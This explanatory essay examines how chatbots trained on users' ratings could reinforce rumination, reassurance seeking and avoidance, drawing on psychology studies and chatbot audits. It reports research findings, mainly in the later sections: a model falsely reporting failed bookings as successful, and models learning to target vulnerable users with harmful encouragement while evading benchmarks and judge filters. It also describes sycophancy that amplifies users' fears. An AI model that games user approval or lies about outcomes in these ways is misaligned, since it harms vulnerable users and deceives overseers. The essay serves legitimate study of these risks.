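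An audit of Facebook found that the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after accounting for how much the content interested them. Yet users told researchers they wanted to see both kinds of friends' posts about equally. The tool that suggests new friends, which people use more deliberately, didn't have the same bias. Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that the feed had learned this bias from quick, automatic clicks.

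In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, the reflective side wants to go on with probability q. With probability p, the impulsive side opens the next post regardless. A post is worth v on average while the reflective side still wants more, and nothing after that, and reading it takes time that would be worth 1 elsewhere. On these assumptions, an average visit lasts

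1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

posts, where the first term counts the posts the user wanted and the second counts those they read after they had had enough. The average benefit of the visit is

(v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, q is 0.8 and p is 0.5. The user reads five wanted posts and one unwanted one, for a benefit of 4. If the platform makes its posts more satisfying, raising q to 0.875, the user reads nine posts and the benefit rises to 7. If it instead makes them harder to put down, raising p to 0.8, the user also reads nine posts, but the benefit falls to 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by visit length alone. With q still at 0.8, the benefit becomes negative once p passes about 0.83, and a user who foresees this stops visiting. In the model, this is why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

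The model is about feeds, but long chats and frequent returns to a support chatbot are just as ambiguous. Star ratings should be better evidence, since people have to stop and think before giving one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan similarly recommend that designers compare more and less automatic behaviours, and survey a small sample of users to learn how behaviour relates to what people want on reflection. This would help with the nights when Ines knows better and carries on anyway, but not if she is sincerely mistaken about what did her good, because she would make the same mistake in the survey.

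Ines's ratings may also depend on her mood at the time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that this may be true of paid annotators who work under strain, but they haven't yet tested it. Suppose Ines picks the comforting reply 90% of the time when upset and 50% of the time when calm. If she makes four fifths of her choices when upset, the system records only the combined rate of 82%, which doesn't show that her preference changes with her mood. This isn't obviously an error, though, because she needs a reply when she is upset, and her preferences then may be the right ones to use.

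### An experiment that measured ratings and distress separately

*An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events* (Batenburg and Das, 2014) tested whether people's ratings of a supportive message match its effect on how they feel. The 115 participants were mostly undergraduates at a university in Amsterdam. Their average age was 22, and three quarters were women.

All participants spent 15 minutes writing about a stressful event in their lives. One group of 54 wrote about their deepest emotions about the event. The other 61 wrote about its consequences, the challenges and opportunities it brought, and their positive thoughts about it. Most participants were then told that another participant would read their story and reply. They actually received one of two prepared messages, and a control group received no message.

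In the comforting message, the sender said that the experience must have been intense, and that they had been through something similar and understood how it felt. In the reappraising message, the sender admired how the writer had dealt with the situation, and said that learning from such experiences is important and that the writer would know better how to cope next time. Participants then reported their emotions and any symptoms, such as a headache, before rating how appropriate, pleasant and supportive the message was.

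| Message | Negative emotion after emotional writing (1–5) | Symptoms after emotional writing (1–5) | Rating of the message, both groups (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reappraising | 1.64 | 1.30 | 3.17 |
| Comforting | 2.35 | 1.86 | 3.21 |
| None | 2.19 | 1.69 | – |

The emotional writers felt better after the reappraising message than after the comforting one or none. The difference between comfort and no message was not statistically significant. Batenburg and Das had expected these writers to benefit most from comfort, reasoning that support should match the person's state. The people who had already written about their event in a more positive light felt about the same whichever message they got.

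Participants nevertheless rated the two messages equally good, and their ratings were almost uncorrelated with negative emotion (0.09) and symptoms (0.11). They felt a little closer to the person who comforted them (2.73 against 2.28), but this difference fell just short of significance. Participants therefore failed to rate the better message higher, which is a weaker finding than a clear preference for the worse one. A reward model trained on these ratings would score the two messages about equally. If its developers also rewarded a feeling of closeness, the model would favor the comforting message.

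The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Batenburg and Das don't describe measuring how people felt just before the message. Someone who was very upset and improved a lot could give a top rating and still feel worse than someone who was barely upset to begin with. So the ratings might track improvement more closely than the correlations suggest. The comparison between messages avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned a message.

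The study has other weaknesses. Each group, including the one that received no message, had only about 18 emotional writers. The evidence that the message's effect depended on writing style also weakened when the researchers controlled for the story's topic (p rose from 0.028 to 0.059). About a third of the participants wrote about something that had happened at least three years earlier, whereas Ines's quarrel had happened that same night. The researchers didn't check how participants felt a week later.

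The study also used only one text for each type of support, and the reappraising text began with praise. If its effect came from the praise rather than the reappraisal, the lesson for chatbots would be quite different. Neither text mentioned anything from the person's own story, whereas a friend or a chatbot would normally respond to the details.

### Relief and recovery

*Beyond the Myth of Venting* (Nils and Rimé, 2012) presents psychologist Bernard Rimé's proposed explanation for why comfort can seem more effective than it is. People talk to others about 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences, and most believe that talking makes the emotion go away. In Rimé's account, talking alone doesn't do this, because it brings back the memory, and the same emotion returns when the person interprets the event as before.

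Three kinds of thought sustain the emotion: a goal that the event blocked, an expectation that it contradicted, and the person's original interpretation of it. For Ines, these would be the cancelled trip, her belief that her friend was loyal, and her sense that the friend despises her. A socio-affective response doesn't change these thoughts. It eases her distress for a while and brings her and the listener closer, but within hours the distress and the need to talk return. If the listener instead offers a cognitive response, which helps her see the event differently, the improvement should last.

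Rimé argues that people readily mistake temporary relief for recovery. On this account, when Ines gives a comforting reply five stars, she is honestly reporting that she feels better at that moment. It would be a mistake to read her rating as a sign that she is getting over the quarrel.

Most people also want comfort at first. Soon after an upsetting event, they tend to hold on to their own view of it, and few say they are looking for a new one. *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* (Rimé, Bouchat and colleagues, 2019) reports that listeners consistently assume the other person wants empathy. The review also cites an analysis of more than 8,000 Twitter users, in which those who comforted others tended to gain followers, while those who used cognitive strategies tended to lose them. Other things could explain that pattern, but it suggests that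 people approve more of comfort in public too.

### Experiments in which a listener comforted or reframed

Two earlier experiments led up to the one by Nils and Rimé. Zech and Rimé (2005) had people talk to an experimenter about an emotional event from their past. Talking didn't help them recover, but those who had shared their emotions still found the session more beneficial than the control groups did. Lepore and colleagues (2004) showed people an upsetting film. Afterwards, some talked to a partner who supported their view of it, some talked to a partner who challenged it, some talked alone, and some didn't talk. Only those whose partner challenged their view recovered better than those who hadn't talked.

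In Nils and Rimé's study, the listeners were 89 psychology students, who each brought a friend, partner or sibling. The guest watched a disturbing nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then discussed it with the student for five to ten minutes. The researchers told some students to be warm and understanding, and others to stay emotionally neutral. Half of each group also had to *reframe* the film by pointing to the good that such images had done, such as stricter laws on sex tourism and the closure of the livestock markets. Two days later, 81 of the guests watched the film again.

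| What guests reported | Warm / neutral listener | Reframing / no reframing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How upset they were, just after the talk (1–10) | 7.01 / 6.23 | 6.17 / 7.10 |
| How upset they were, two days later (1–10) | No significant difference | 5.70 / 7.08 |
| Closeness to the listener, just after the talk (1–7) | 6.46 / 5.95 | No significant difference |
| Benefit of the talk, two days later (1–7) | 4.51 / 3.96 (not quite significant) | No significant difference |

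The guests whose listener reframed the film were less upset by it, even when they watched it again two days later. A warm listener left people slightly *more* upset at first, as Rimé had predicted. It also made them feel closer to the listener and less lonely, though both effects had gone two days later. (The 2019 review states that cognitive responses make people lonelier, but Nils and Rimé found no effect of reframing on loneliness.)

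The last row of the table matters most for reward models. Two of the three questions about benefit were whether the talk had given the guest a different perspective on the film and whether it had reduced their negative feelings. By the other measures, reframing had done both, since guests who received it had a more positive view of human nature and reported fewer negative feelings. Yet they didn't rate the conversation as significantly more beneficial than the other guests did. With only 81 people, a small difference could have gone undetected.

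One plausible reason is that it is harder to judge how much a conversation helped than to report a mood. The guests knew how upset they were, but to judge the conversation's effect they also needed to know how upset they would have been after a different one, which nobody can observe. If this is the reason, developers won't solve the problem just by waiting a day or two before asking for a rating. They could learn more by asking Ines how much the quarrel still bothers her, provided they can compare her answers after different kinds of reply.

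This carries over only partly to personal troubles, because the film upset people about the suffering of strangers and their friends could respond with encouraging facts. Nobody can offer Ines such facts without knowing why her friend shouted at her. It is also odd for a close friend to stay emotionally neutral, so the lower closeness in those groups may partly be a reaction to coldness.

Evidence from daily life fits part of Rimé's account. In *Social Support Predicts Differential Use, but not Differential Effectiveness, of Expressive Suppression*, Pauw, Medland and colleagues (2022) sent 179 adults in Melbourne about nine short surveys a day for three weeks. When people had talked about their emotions more than usual, their positive feelings rose slightly, by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of extra talking, but their negative feelings didn't change. The surveys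 didn't record whether the listener had offered comfort or helped the person reframe the situation. People also choose when to talk, so the study can't show that talking caused the rise.

### The case for trusting users' preferences

These experiments give reason to doubt that ratings measure relief, but they don't show that developers would do better by overriding the ratings. There are also good arguments for leaving the choice to the user.

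Comfort has benefits of its own. Guests with a warm listener felt closer to someone and less lonely, and a person may reasonably want that more than a lower score for negative emotion. Less distress also isn't always an improvement. If Ines's friend has belittled her for years, her anger is justified and may help her end the friendship. A reply suggesting that the friend spoke out of panic might calm her and lead her back to the friend. Batenburg and Das measured how bad people felt, which doesn't show whether a more hopeful view of the event was true.

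Attempts to change someone's mind can also hurt. Batenburg and Das mention a study in which cancer patients described empathy, concern and simple company as helpful, and criticism or minimization as unhelpful. Telling someone during treatment that such experiences are good to learn from could easily sound like minimization. Unwanted advice or reframing may do harm even if it would have helped someone else, and the user is in a good position to notice that it is unwanted.

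People may also need to feel understood before a new perspective can help them. Some psychologists think people need comfort during a crisis and help making sense of it only later. The experiments are compatible with this, but neither tested reframing as the first thing someone hears. In Amsterdam, the reappraising message worked for people who had just spent 15 minutes putting their feelings into words, and Nils and Rimé's guests described the film and their reaction to it during the talk.

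A supporter can offer both warmth and reframing. Nils and Rimé found no sign that warmth weakened the effect of reframing, although with about 22 people in each of the four groups they could have missed a moderate effect. In *As Strong as We Are United*, Moura, Camilo and Luís (2021) take Rimé's account to mean that lasting recovery requires both. They asked 68 women about their treatment for breast cancer, which had ended more than seven years earlier on average. Women who recalled using reinterpretation more also recalled better social and family wellbeing during treatment. This is weak support, because both measures relied on memory.

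Users also know things that no one else does. Ines knows the friend, the tone of the call and what has helped her before. What is best for her may also differ from what is best on average. If the scores in Amsterdam followed a normal distribution, there would be about a one-in-four chance that a random person who received comfort felt better than a random person who received reappraisal. Some of that overlap comes from differences in how people felt beforehand, but some people may do better with comfort.

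Economists face the same difficulty when they try to improve people's decisions. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* that people make mistakes even on important decisions, but also want different things. Leaving their choices alone does little about the mistakes, while steering everyone in one direction requires assuming what is good for all of them. Ludwig and colleagues propose that algorithms instead act as "thought partners" that help people reach choices they would stand by on reflection. A chatbot could, for example, ask Ines on a calm afternoon what she would like it to do on her bad nights. She could then weigh her own priorities, although she would still be relying on her impression of what had helped.

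Critics of revealed preference don't claim to have a perfect replacement. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's wishes as the person's real preferences, but they acknowledge that this is a choice of perspective. Kleinberg and Mullainathan go further, saying that no one can hope to measure true preferences. A developer who discounts Ines's five stars is therefore relying on a theory about her that may be wrong.

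The case for trusting users is strongest on what they can observe or decide for themselves: whether a reply felt intrusive, whether they are ready for another point of view, and whether they prefer company or a solution. It is weakest on whether a reply made them less upset than another would have. A single star rating combines all these judgments.

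## How a fitted preference could sustain rumination, avoidance and reassurance seeking

If Ines talked to a chatbot only once, a rating that overstated how much it had helped her would matter little. But rumination, reassurance seeking and avoidance depend on repetition. In each pattern, something upsets the person, they ask for a certain kind of help, and the reply brings relief. The relief takes the place of an experience that might have changed how they see or handle the problem, so the upset returns and they ask again. Most of the research behind this account is about friends, families and patients, not chatbots.

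### Going over a hurt together

When Ines goes over the phone call with the chatbot at bedtime, it agrees that the remark was hurtful and asks whether the friend has treated her like this before. Ines remembers a forgotten birthday. She feels understood, but goes to sleep with another grievance. She hasn't found out why her friend shouted or decided what to do, so the question is still unresolved the next night.

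Friends have conversations like this too. Rose (2002), in *Co–Rumination in the Friendships of Girls and Boys*, introduced the term co-rumination and surveyed 608 pupils between the third and ninth grades. Rose proposed that co-rumination would go with both better friendships and worse moods, because confiding builds closeness while dwelling on negative things causes distress.

Later research summarized in *Problem Talk in Adolescence* found that friends who co-ruminate tend to be close and to become closer, but also tend to develop more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Closeness in turn seems to encourage more co-rumination. Among girls, symptoms have risen alongside this cycle, while boys who co-ruminated became closer friends without the rise in symptoms. *The association of Big-Five personality with co-rumination and its trade-off effect* notes, however, that results on gender conflict.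 If these girls had rated their friends as listeners, they would probably have given high ratings to the ones they co-ruminated with.

Part of the harm may happen during the conversation. People feel angrier, sadder or more nervous as they co-ruminate, particularly if neither friend tries to move on to a distraction or a solution, according to *Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination*. The habit may also carry over to time spent alone. *Talking Together, Thinking Alone* (Felton, Cole and colleagues, 2019), a study of 360 young people aged about 10 to 16, found that co-rumination helped explain why girls ruminate more than boys.

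Feeling supported by a friend and dwelling on problems together (co-rumination) can be linked to opposite outcomes. *Co‐Rumination as a Moderator Between Best‐Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* measured both in teenagers. Those who felt well supported by their best friend had less anxiety, depression and stress than their earlier symptoms predicted, while those who co-ruminated more had more. The effects were small (standardized coefficients between 0.12 and 0.20 in absolute value). The study measured co-rumination at the same time as the later symptoms, so distress may have led to co-rumination instead of the reverse. *Perceived Support from Best Friends and Depressive Symptoms During Adolescence* linked support to a relative increase in depressive symptoms among pairs of friends who already had more of them, and co-rumination is one possible explanation.

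Co-rumination may also help some people. Van Zalk and Tillfors (2017), in *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms*, surveyed 526 teenagers three times and asked about co-rumination with online friends. Social anxiety predicted later depressive symptoms, but co-rumination weakened this link among the more socially anxious. Using a chatbot is perhaps more like talking to an online friend than to a classmate. For someone who finds it hard to talk to anyone, going over a problem with a sympathetic listener may be better than going over it alone.

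It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. When two teenagers co-ruminate, each brings their own troubles. A chatbot has none to add, which could make the conversation less gloomy. But a friend eventually wants to sleep or talk about something else, while a chatbot can keep responding, so the rumination could last longer.

### Reassurance that wears off

When Ines asks whether she is selfish, the chatbot replies that a selfish person wouldn't worry about it, and she relaxes for a while. But she gets no chance to learn that the doubt would have faded anyway, or that she could have gone to bed without an answer. Because relief came after asking, she feels she has to ask about the next doubt too.

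*Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026) summarizes the clinical research behind this account. In health anxiety, reassurance lowers fear for a while but strengthens the belief that there was a threat to check. Repeated checking has a similar effect and leaves people less confident that the danger has passed. During a panic attack, a person takes a racing heart for a sign of catastrophe, and the fear makes the heart race more. Checking and asking for reassurance then become *safety behaviours*, which the person uses to feel safe but which help keep the fear going. Cognitive behavioural therapy for panic teaches patients to question these interpretations and to face the sensations and situations they fear. Much of the evidence on reassurance comes from health anxiety, and Pan and colleagues argue that the mechanism also applies to panic. The evidence applies even less directly to a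 worry about being selfish.

Relatives often provide the reassurance. Clinicians who treat anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) call it *family accommodation* when relatives change their own behaviour to spare someone distress. They might answer the same question every night, wait while the person checks the door again, or make a phone call on their behalf. Accommodation is hard to stop because it relieves distress at once and refusing can seem cruel. Therapists often coach relatives to cut back gradually while remaining sympathetic. A chatbot that answers Ines every time accommodates her in the same way, and it will keep answering when her sister might have lost patience.

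### Putting off the feared conversation

Tom wants to write to his friend and dreads the reply. He asks the chatbot to improve his message, and it suggests a warmer opening and a shorter apology. He feels he has done something about the quarrel, so he puts off sending the message until tomorrow. He has learned nothing about how his friend would react. By the next evening the silence is a day longer, and the message seems to need more work.

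A chatbot can therefore reinforce avoidance without comforting anyone. Tom likes the practical help he gets, so a reward fitted to his preferences would favour better and better drafts, even though he needs to send one.

People can also use a chatbot to avoid other people. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that talking to a chatbot carries no risk of rejection and doesn't require considering another person's needs. They suggest that socially anxious people may come to prefer chatbot conversations, which would slow their recovery and leave them fewer chances to test their fears against reality.

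One survey gives some support to the idea that people choose chatbots to avoid the social downsides of confiding in a person. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. The most common reason for choosing a chatbot over a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%). Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

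Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that people who keep taking their distress to a chatbot have fewer opportunities to learn whether others would respond with care. They cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how much helping would inconvenience them. They add that a fear of being a burden isn't necessarily mistaken in a crisis or an unsafe relationship.

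The same kind of help can also reduce avoidance. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 young adults to imagine how a chatbot should support them, and some wanted to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it. If Tom sends his message after the second draft, the chatbot has helped him prepare, but a rating of the draft would be the same whether or not he sent it.

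### How a personalized reward would close the loop

An ordinary chatbot might well console Ines every night and polish Tom's message. With a personalized reward, their relief would also influence the system's later replies. Suppose Ines asks again whether she is selfish, and the system offers two replies. One reassures her, and the other mentions that she also asked on Monday and Tuesday and suggests leaving the question until morning. She picks the reassurance and feels better. The system adds her choice to her user representation, scores reassuring replies higher the next night, and sends more of them.

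With strong optimization, as in the earlier example, Ines could get listening replies more than 98% of the time. At that rate, there is about a 63% chance that 30 replies in a row are all listening replies. She can't choose a reply she never sees, so the system also stops collecting evidence that might correct it.

The loop also affects how much data each person gives the system. If a reply settles Ines's question for good, she rates it and doesn't ask again, but if the relief lasts only an hour, she comes back and rates another reply. The system would therefore get the most ratings from people whose relief keeps fading, and most of those ratings would come from their bad nights.

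Several conditions have to hold before this does any harm.

- Ines must prefer the reply that keeps the pattern going at the moment she chooses. Batenburg and Das's participants showed no clear preference of this kind.
- The system must make use of her preference. Kim and Kim found that some personalized reward models end up ignoring the user representation.
- The problem must come back, and she must keep bringing it to the same system.
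- The reply must displace something more useful. If she phones her friend the next day anyway, an evening of comfort has cost her nothing.

Ordinary events could also break the loop. Ines may tire of hearing the same thing and give it two stars, in which case the reward would discourage the repetition. She may also ask for something else. A system that puts the current request first would respond immediately, but one that infers a fixed type from her choices would change slowly. In the earlier example with two types of user, each choice of listening multiplies the odds that she is a listener by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each choice of advice divides them by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. After three choices of listening, it takes three choices of advice before the system's estimate favours her being an advice seeker. After twenty choices of listening, it takes sixteen of advice, and she can make those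 choices only if the system still offers her advice.

Ines may also get better. If the friend calls and they make up, she has no reason to keep asking. Some loops will end this way whatever the chatbot does. But people who no longer need help may not come back to rate the reply that helped them, so the system has little data on its successes.

### Tests with simulated users

The chatbot studies described here concern general products such as ChatGPT, which do not use a reward fitted to each user. These studies can show whether chatbot replies reinforce rumination, avoidance and reassurance seeking, and whether users get stuck in these patterns, but not whether personalization makes the problem worse.

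Dohnány and colleagues argue that a loop can form in a single conversation without further training. A user expresses a fear and the chatbot goes along with it. To the user, this looks like confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, so they express the fear more strongly. The stronger statement then becomes part of the text the chatbot responds to next. Dohnány and colleagues call this *bidirectional belief amplification* and compare it to a *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Two of the psychiatrists in the group report similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. A milder version could happen to Ines if each reply accepted that her friend despises her.

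Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a more or less paranoid employee whose team hadn't invited them to lunch, another played the chatbot, and a third rated the paranoia in every message. More paranoia in the chatbot's message predicted more in the employee's next one (a coefficient of 0.37), and the effect in the other direction was similar (0.45). However, the chatbot had instructions to adopt one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia, so the experiment shows how such a conversation can develop, but not how often a chatbot would reinforce paranoia without those instructions. Because the users were simulated, it also reveals little about how people's beliefs change. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

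A larger audit, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), covered reassurance and avoidance directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played users with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment (fear of abandonment and a need for reassurance). Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, becoming close to the chatbot, or "reassurance and avoidance". Each combination of vulnerability and aim had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. An LLM judge scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was from 1 to 10. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so the scores don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use.

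Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and with those who wanted dependence, permission for something risky, or admiration for an extreme state. Their behaviour was least concerning with users who had OCD and, of the six aims, with users who sought reassurance or short-term relief. Insecure attachment ranked in the middle of the vulnerabilities.

The audit could not capture the harm reassurance does when someone asks for it day after day. Each conversation started afresh and ended after at most ten turns, and the researchers tested the chatbots without any memory of the user. A single kind answer to Ines's question would rightly get a low score, so this result doesn't show that chatbots handle reassurance well.

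In the audit, Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one better reply could change the rest of a conversation. They took conversations in which a chatbot's reply had scored 7 or more, replaced the first such reply with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original version, and the effect showed no clear sign of fading. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that a loop can weaken even if the user stays the same.

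All of these scores rely on an LLM judge. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41, so it is evidently hard to rate how concerning a single reply is. The chatbots date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

### What users have reported

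In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 74.8% of people found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3% found them harmful or destabilizing that often. The half of the sample who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits, but they scored about half a standard deviation higher on reliance and on exposure to replies that normalized harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Because the survey relied on people's memories and took place at one point in time, it can't show whether chatbots added to anyone's distress or whether more distressed people had different conversations.

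Exposure to such replies was not related to how often people used chatbots, which counts against the idea that more use simply means more harm. The chatbot's behaviour seems to matter more. Sycophancy, which 73.8% had encountered, correlated with negative outcomes more strongly than any other behaviour did (0.39). Warmth (0.36) and help with organizing one's thoughts (0.35) correlated with positive outcomes.

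The participants also ranked seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot when they turned to it for support. They considered all seven important, but ranked honesty about uncertainty and limitations first, respectful pushback fourth and emotional warmth last. These rankings are stated preferences, and the survey didn't test whether the participants' choices would match them. The same people might choose a warm reply over an honest one on a bad night, and a reward model trained on those choices would then move away from what they say they want.

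One participant found it hard to stop using AI and connected this with having pushed people away for fear of burdening them. Another used it to calm down from panic attacks and said it hadn't replaced human support. People whose chatbot suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted (an odds ratio of 2). There was no such association for suggestions to seek professional help. The association may only reflect that chatbots suggest contacting someone to people who have someone to call.

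Pan and colleagues studied three years of ChatGPT use by one person, Pan himself, a researcher in his twenties with panic disorder. He reconstructed 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms from conversations, health records and diaries. He had used ChatGPT in 31 of them.

In one episode, Pan felt dizzy, measured his blood pressure at 150/90 and feared he might die. ChatGPT told him that this reading alone wasn't an emergency. He measured again, got a higher number and asked whether a blood vessel could burst. ChatGPT advised him not to keep measuring just to see the number fall. When he reported that the reading was "finally" normal, it remarked on the word and asked him to stop measuring. Pan then said he had checked more than 30 times in half an hour. The records don't show whether he stopped.

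Pan classified 792 of ChatGPT's replies by their main role, and found 114 that mainly reassured him and 97 that mainly tried to interrupt his checking. If he disliked being told to stop, a reward fitted to his immediate approval could have made attempts to interrupt his checking rarer. He doesn't report ratings, so this is a guess.

Other replies kept the worry going. After Pan said he had taken his prescribed sedative, ChatGPT listed serious reactions to watch for, which gave him new symptoms to check just as the panic was easing. On another occasion, it told him he could stop monitoring his blood pressure if his readings stayed within a certain range for the next 48 to 72 hours. He immediately asked whether his blood pressure was stable *now*. ChatGPT said it was and offered another set of criteria.

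Pan's counsellor worried that ChatGPT would agree with him too readily, and that he might withdraw from other people if he used it in place of counselling. Pan noticed that when he shared his reflections with ChatGPT, he often got comfort or an explanation instead of help in examining his habits. His friends and family did things he hadn't asked for, such as suggesting that he take off the watch he was using to check his heart rate.

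Yet Pan also describes lasting benefits. When his hands and feet went numb, ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can cause this, and he became less afraid of the sensation. He doesn't recall it troubling him after autumn 2025. The same conversation included unsafe advice about breathing into a paper bag. He felt less caught up in searching for illnesses online, and he prepared questions for his doctor with ChatGPT's help. He called friends and family less often during attacks but stayed in touch with them. His full panic attacks became much less frequent, though he was also receiving medication and counselling and doesn't credit ChatGPT alone.

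This is one person's account, and Pan did all the coding himself, but it shows that someone can ask for reassurance repeatedly in one episode and manage without it in another. In June 2026, when he had panic-like symptoms around a performance, his bandmates' encouragement got him through, and he used neither ChatGPT nor the sedative.

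## What happens when models are trained on users' approval

The loop described for Ines does harm only if training picks up the preference that keeps her stuck and makes the model produce more replies that satisfy it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the first controlled demonstration that this can happen, using simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful replies. Meta, OpenAI and a group led from the University of Oxford have since reported milder effects from training models on real people's approval.

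### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

The experiment imitates a company that releases a chatbot, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, retrains the chatbot on them and releases it again. Williams and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that already had safety training. Another copy of the model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from their point of view. Training then made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations, which counted as thumbs up, and less likely to give replies like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth, which counted as thumbs down. The new version talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

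In the therapy setting, the chatbot received a short memory of each user's age, job, history and character traits, and one message about a problem such as drinking, gambling, anger or social isolation. These users wanted to hear that they could carry on, and gave high ratings to replies that told them so. The chatbot's replies were harmless at first, but within a few rounds of training it began to leave out the risks and encourage the behaviour. In one reply after training, it told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that taking medication from work to sell would only be borrowing.

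The same procedure also led a booking assistant to claim that a failed booking had gone through, and a chatbot that answered political questions to agree with extreme views.

### When only 2% of users reward harmful replies

Few real people would reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues also tried mixed populations. Most users gave sensible feedback, and the chatbot's memories of them described them as independent. A minority rewarded harmful encouragement and were described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

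The experiment had no separate reward model, but the same reply earned different scores from different users, as it would with a personalized reward model. A policy gets the highest total score by treating the two groups differently, and the memories contained enough information to tell the groups apart.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the difference with a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days and is struggling to stay awake at work. They gave the same message to a model trained with 10% vulnerable users and changed only the character traits in the chatbot's memory of him. When the memory described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model told him to take a small dose. When it described him as open to other ways of managing stress, the model warned him about relapse and offered to help him plan his week.

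Models can also learn to target users by a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In one test, half the users rewarded harmful replies, and their memories differed from the other users' only in saying that they liked red instead of blue. The model learned to target them even faster than when their memories described them as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the model started with identical information about both groups and had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

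This makes it hard to check a user representation for danger. A reviewer might delete "easily persuaded" from Ines's profile but leave in her favourite colour, the hour she usually writes or her friend's name. Any of these could be the cue if it happened to correlate with a certain pattern of ratings.

### Why average scores hide the problem

Suppose a company has 1,000 users, 20 of whom reward harmful replies. An expert scores the replies' quality from 1 to 10, and the users rate their satisfaction on the same scale. The numbers below are invented.

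| Score | The other 980 users | The 20 affected users | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's score before training | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |
| Expert's score after training | 8 | 2 | 7.88 |
| Users' rating before training | 8 | 5 | 7.94 |
| Users' rating after training | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

The replies to the 20 affected users are now far worse, but the expert's average has fallen by only 0.12, which could easily be mistaken for noise. The users' average has gone up, so a company that compared the two versions by user satisfaction would release the harmful one. A reviewer who read one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 35% chance of missing all 20 affected users.

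Standard benchmarks can miss the problem because their questions lack the backgrounds that trigger the harmful replies. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language on their models. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training. Even models trained only on users who rewarded harmful replies often showed no change.

### Attempts to prevent it

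One remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

The other remedy was to have an LLM judge remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, though no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of booking instead. The judge was worse at detecting this subtler behaviour, even though its instructions included an explanation of the deception to look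 for.

The filter might do even worse with emotional support, where comfort may be harmful only because it is repeated, and a judge that reads one conversation at a time can't detect that repetition.

### How far the experiment carries over

Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they didn't test the largest models of the time. No published study appears to have repeated the 2% experiment with a current leading model or with real users. Williams and colleagues note that running it with real users would be expensive and might be unethical.

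The simulated users are a more serious limitation. The experimenters wrote some of them to be gullible and to reward bad advice, so the result shows what training does if such people exist and rate consistently, but not how many of them there are. Real ratings are less consistent, and real users' preference for the worse response may be weaker. Batenburg and Das's participants, for example, rated the comforting message and the more effective one about equally. A small or inconsistent difference in ratings would have less effect on what the model learns.

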